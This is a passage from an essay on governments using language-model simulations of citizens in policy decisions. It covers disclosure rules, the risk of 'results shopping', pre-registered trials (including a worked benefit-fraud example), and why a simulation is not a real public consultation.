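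The task force advises against reporting the number of simulated respondents, because it is a poor indicator of data quality. Its sample disclosure also states that simulated responses have no margin of error. An ordinary margin of error accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, so it would not reflect a bias that all the simulated people share.

AAPOR's code explicitly covers simulated people, but it is a professional code for survey researchers, not a law for governments. Its main disclosure duties apply when researchers release results to the public or a client. A consultancy that simulated benefit claimants for a ministry would have to explain its methods to the ministry. The ministry could then drop its checks on real claimants without telling the public about the simulation.

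More general official rules may also apply. In Britain, Government Communications has a policy on generative AI that requires its staff to follow official guidance such as the AI Playbook for UK Government. The policy's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text in response to prompts, so it seems to cover the model behind a tool like Echo. But an agency could follow general rules on AI and still use simulated claimants who cheat less often than real ones. The UK Statistics Authority has ethics guidance on synthetic data, but that term traditionally means artificial records with the same statistical patterns as a real dataset, so the guidance may not be enough for people played by a language model.

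The people whose words go into a simulation need protection as well. The Insights Association's *Code in Action*, guidance from a market research industry body, advises researchers to tell people if their data may be used in simulations. If the original consent didn't cover this, researchers should consider carefully whether to use the data. An agency that wanted to turn old focus-group transcripts into personas would face this problem.

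### Preventing a search for the right answer

Suppose a minister wants to abolish checks on a benefit, and doing so would save money if fewer than 15 percent of ineligible people cheated. Her office runs 20 simulations with slightly different prompts. They predict that between 3 and 25 percent would cheat, and the office publishes only the simulation that predicted 3 percent. It could disclose the model, the prompt and every setting for that simulation without revealing the other 19.

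Novelli and colleagues call this "results shopping". It is easier with simulations than with focus groups because rerunning a simulation costs little. Verian, a research agency with a stake in human surveys, notes that small changes to a prompt can drastically change the results.

Medical researchers limit a similar problem by registering their trials in advance. The minister's office could publish its model, prompts and prediction before seeing any human results. It could also state in advance what result would make it keep the checks. Verasight's Senate forecasts show that fixing a prediction in advance is practical. The office should also publish any later simulations, because otherwise it could register one and quietly rely on another.

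Novelli and colleagues also propose dividing the work among three groups. One would commission the simulation, another would interpret it, and a third could challenge the result and demand a different simulation or a test with real people. For high-stakes decisions, the proposal adds an outside audit. An auditor could check what the simulated people were able to do and might notice, for example, that none of them could lie.

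Qu proposes repeating the simulation with several models, reasoning that the results are probably valid if the models agree. This would catch a fault in one model but not a bias they all share. In the public goods games described earlier, for example, a designer who trusted the majority of models would have expected a voluntary scheme to strengthen over time.

### Three decisions

A council that wants to reword a recycling leaflet needs few safeguards. It can use simulated readers to find confusing sentences, ask a few residents to read the new version, and then post each version to randomly chosen streets. If the new one does worse, the council can go back to the old one. A leaflet about which medicines are dangerous to combine would need much more testing, because one misunderstanding could kill somebody.

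Choosing an auction format is harder to reverse, since a government may sell a licence only once in 20 years. Simulated bidders can help narrow down the formats, but they often make different mistakes from people. If a licence is worth $50 million, a format that raises 1 percent more brings in an extra $500,000, enough to pay for more than 30 human studies at the earlier figure of about $15,000 each. The government should also have an outside specialist look for ways bidders could collude, and repeat the human test with experienced bidders if the first one used students.

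Removing checks from a benefit calls for the strongest safeguards, because the decision depends on how people behave when they could gain by lying. In the town that pays $1,000 grants, 400 ineligible people could make false claims, and the checks cost $60,000. The town could record the simulation's prediction that 5 percent would cheat, then drop the checks in one district with 100 ineligible people. It would decide in advance to drop them in the other districts only if there were eight or fewer false claims.

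| Real share who would cheat | Expected false claims in the district | Chance that the town extends the change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 94% |
| 15% (break-even) | 15 | 3% |
| 30% | 30 | Almost zero |

These chances apply only if people decide independently. If they copy each other, the town would need to run the trial in several districts. If 30 percent cheat, the town loses about $30,000 to false claims in the trial and saves perhaps $15,000 on checks. The net loss of about $15,000 is a quarter of what the town would lose by dropping the checks everywhere.

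The town would have to count false claims from records it already holds, because announcing an audit would again give people a reason to be honest. The trial would also have to last long enough for news of the change to spread. Even if it goes well, the town should add one district at a time and set a limit in advance, such as restoring the checks if false claims exceed 15 per 100 ineligible people. Without one, officials who had publicly supported the change could keep finding reasons to wait for more data.

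### Why an accurate simulation is still not a consultation

Suppose every simulated resident gave the same answer the real person would have given. Could the town cancel its public consultation?

There is a reasonable case for using simulations more widely, because real consultations have serious faults. Novelli and colleagues note that focus groups typically have only six to ten members, that people with flexible schedules, such as students and retirees, are more likely to attend, and that one or two confident speakers can dominate. GovTech reports that organising focus groups and analysing the results can take months. Simulated constituents can answer new questions immediately and explain their reasoning, and Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* (2024) adds that they could represent groups too small to poll well. For an agency that would otherwise consult nobody, even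 a rough simulation might be an improvement.

These advantages are smaller than they look. Rothschild and colleagues expect simulations to be least accurate for the groups most expensive to reach, which are often the groups officials most need help understanding. Staff who stop running focus groups may also lose the ability to tell polite agreement from real support. Novelli and colleagues point out that a party couldn't quickly rebuild this skill in a crisis, and a government department probably couldn't either.

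Even a perfect simulation would leave out part of what makes a consultation legitimate. If a flawless forecast showed that a candidate would win an election by ten points, she still couldn't take office without the vote. Her authority comes from people choosing her, and until they vote they are free to change their minds. A consultation gives people less power than an election, but it lets them put their case to the officials who will decide, ask for reasons and object if the answer is poor. A simulated resident might raise the same objection as a real one, but the real resident wouldn't know that anyone had raised it, so couldn't hold the officials to their reply.

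The Lee Kuan Yew School's article asks how people would feel if a government told them that it hadn't asked for their views, but that "the model predicts what you would probably say". Many would doubt that anyone had heard them. People may be more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they have had a chance to argue against it.

Simulated opinion could also change real opinion. In her interview with Karpas, the political communication researcher Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries about leaders who ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public. If a mayor announces, based on a simulation, that most residents support a new charge, some may support it too because they believe their neighbours do. A later survey of real people could then seem to confirm the simulation.

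eWEEK's article proposes that communities should be able to see, contest and correct the way a simulation represents them, and that simulations should never replace consultation required by law. To contest a simulation, people need something to compare it with. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, is developing a test that gives a model a group's earlier answers, asks it to predict the spread of answers to a new question, and compares the prediction with the real answers. A tenants' association could use such a comparison to show that a city's simulated tenants were wrong. But there is no agreed standard for how close a prediction has to be, and tenants who accepted its accuracy might still want to speak for themselves.

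Consultation can't replace a trial either. Residents at a public meeting might sincerely support ending the checks, and 30 percent of ineligible people might still cheat without them. The town can learn from the meeting whether residents consider the checks fair, but people who plan to make false claims are unlikely to say so there.
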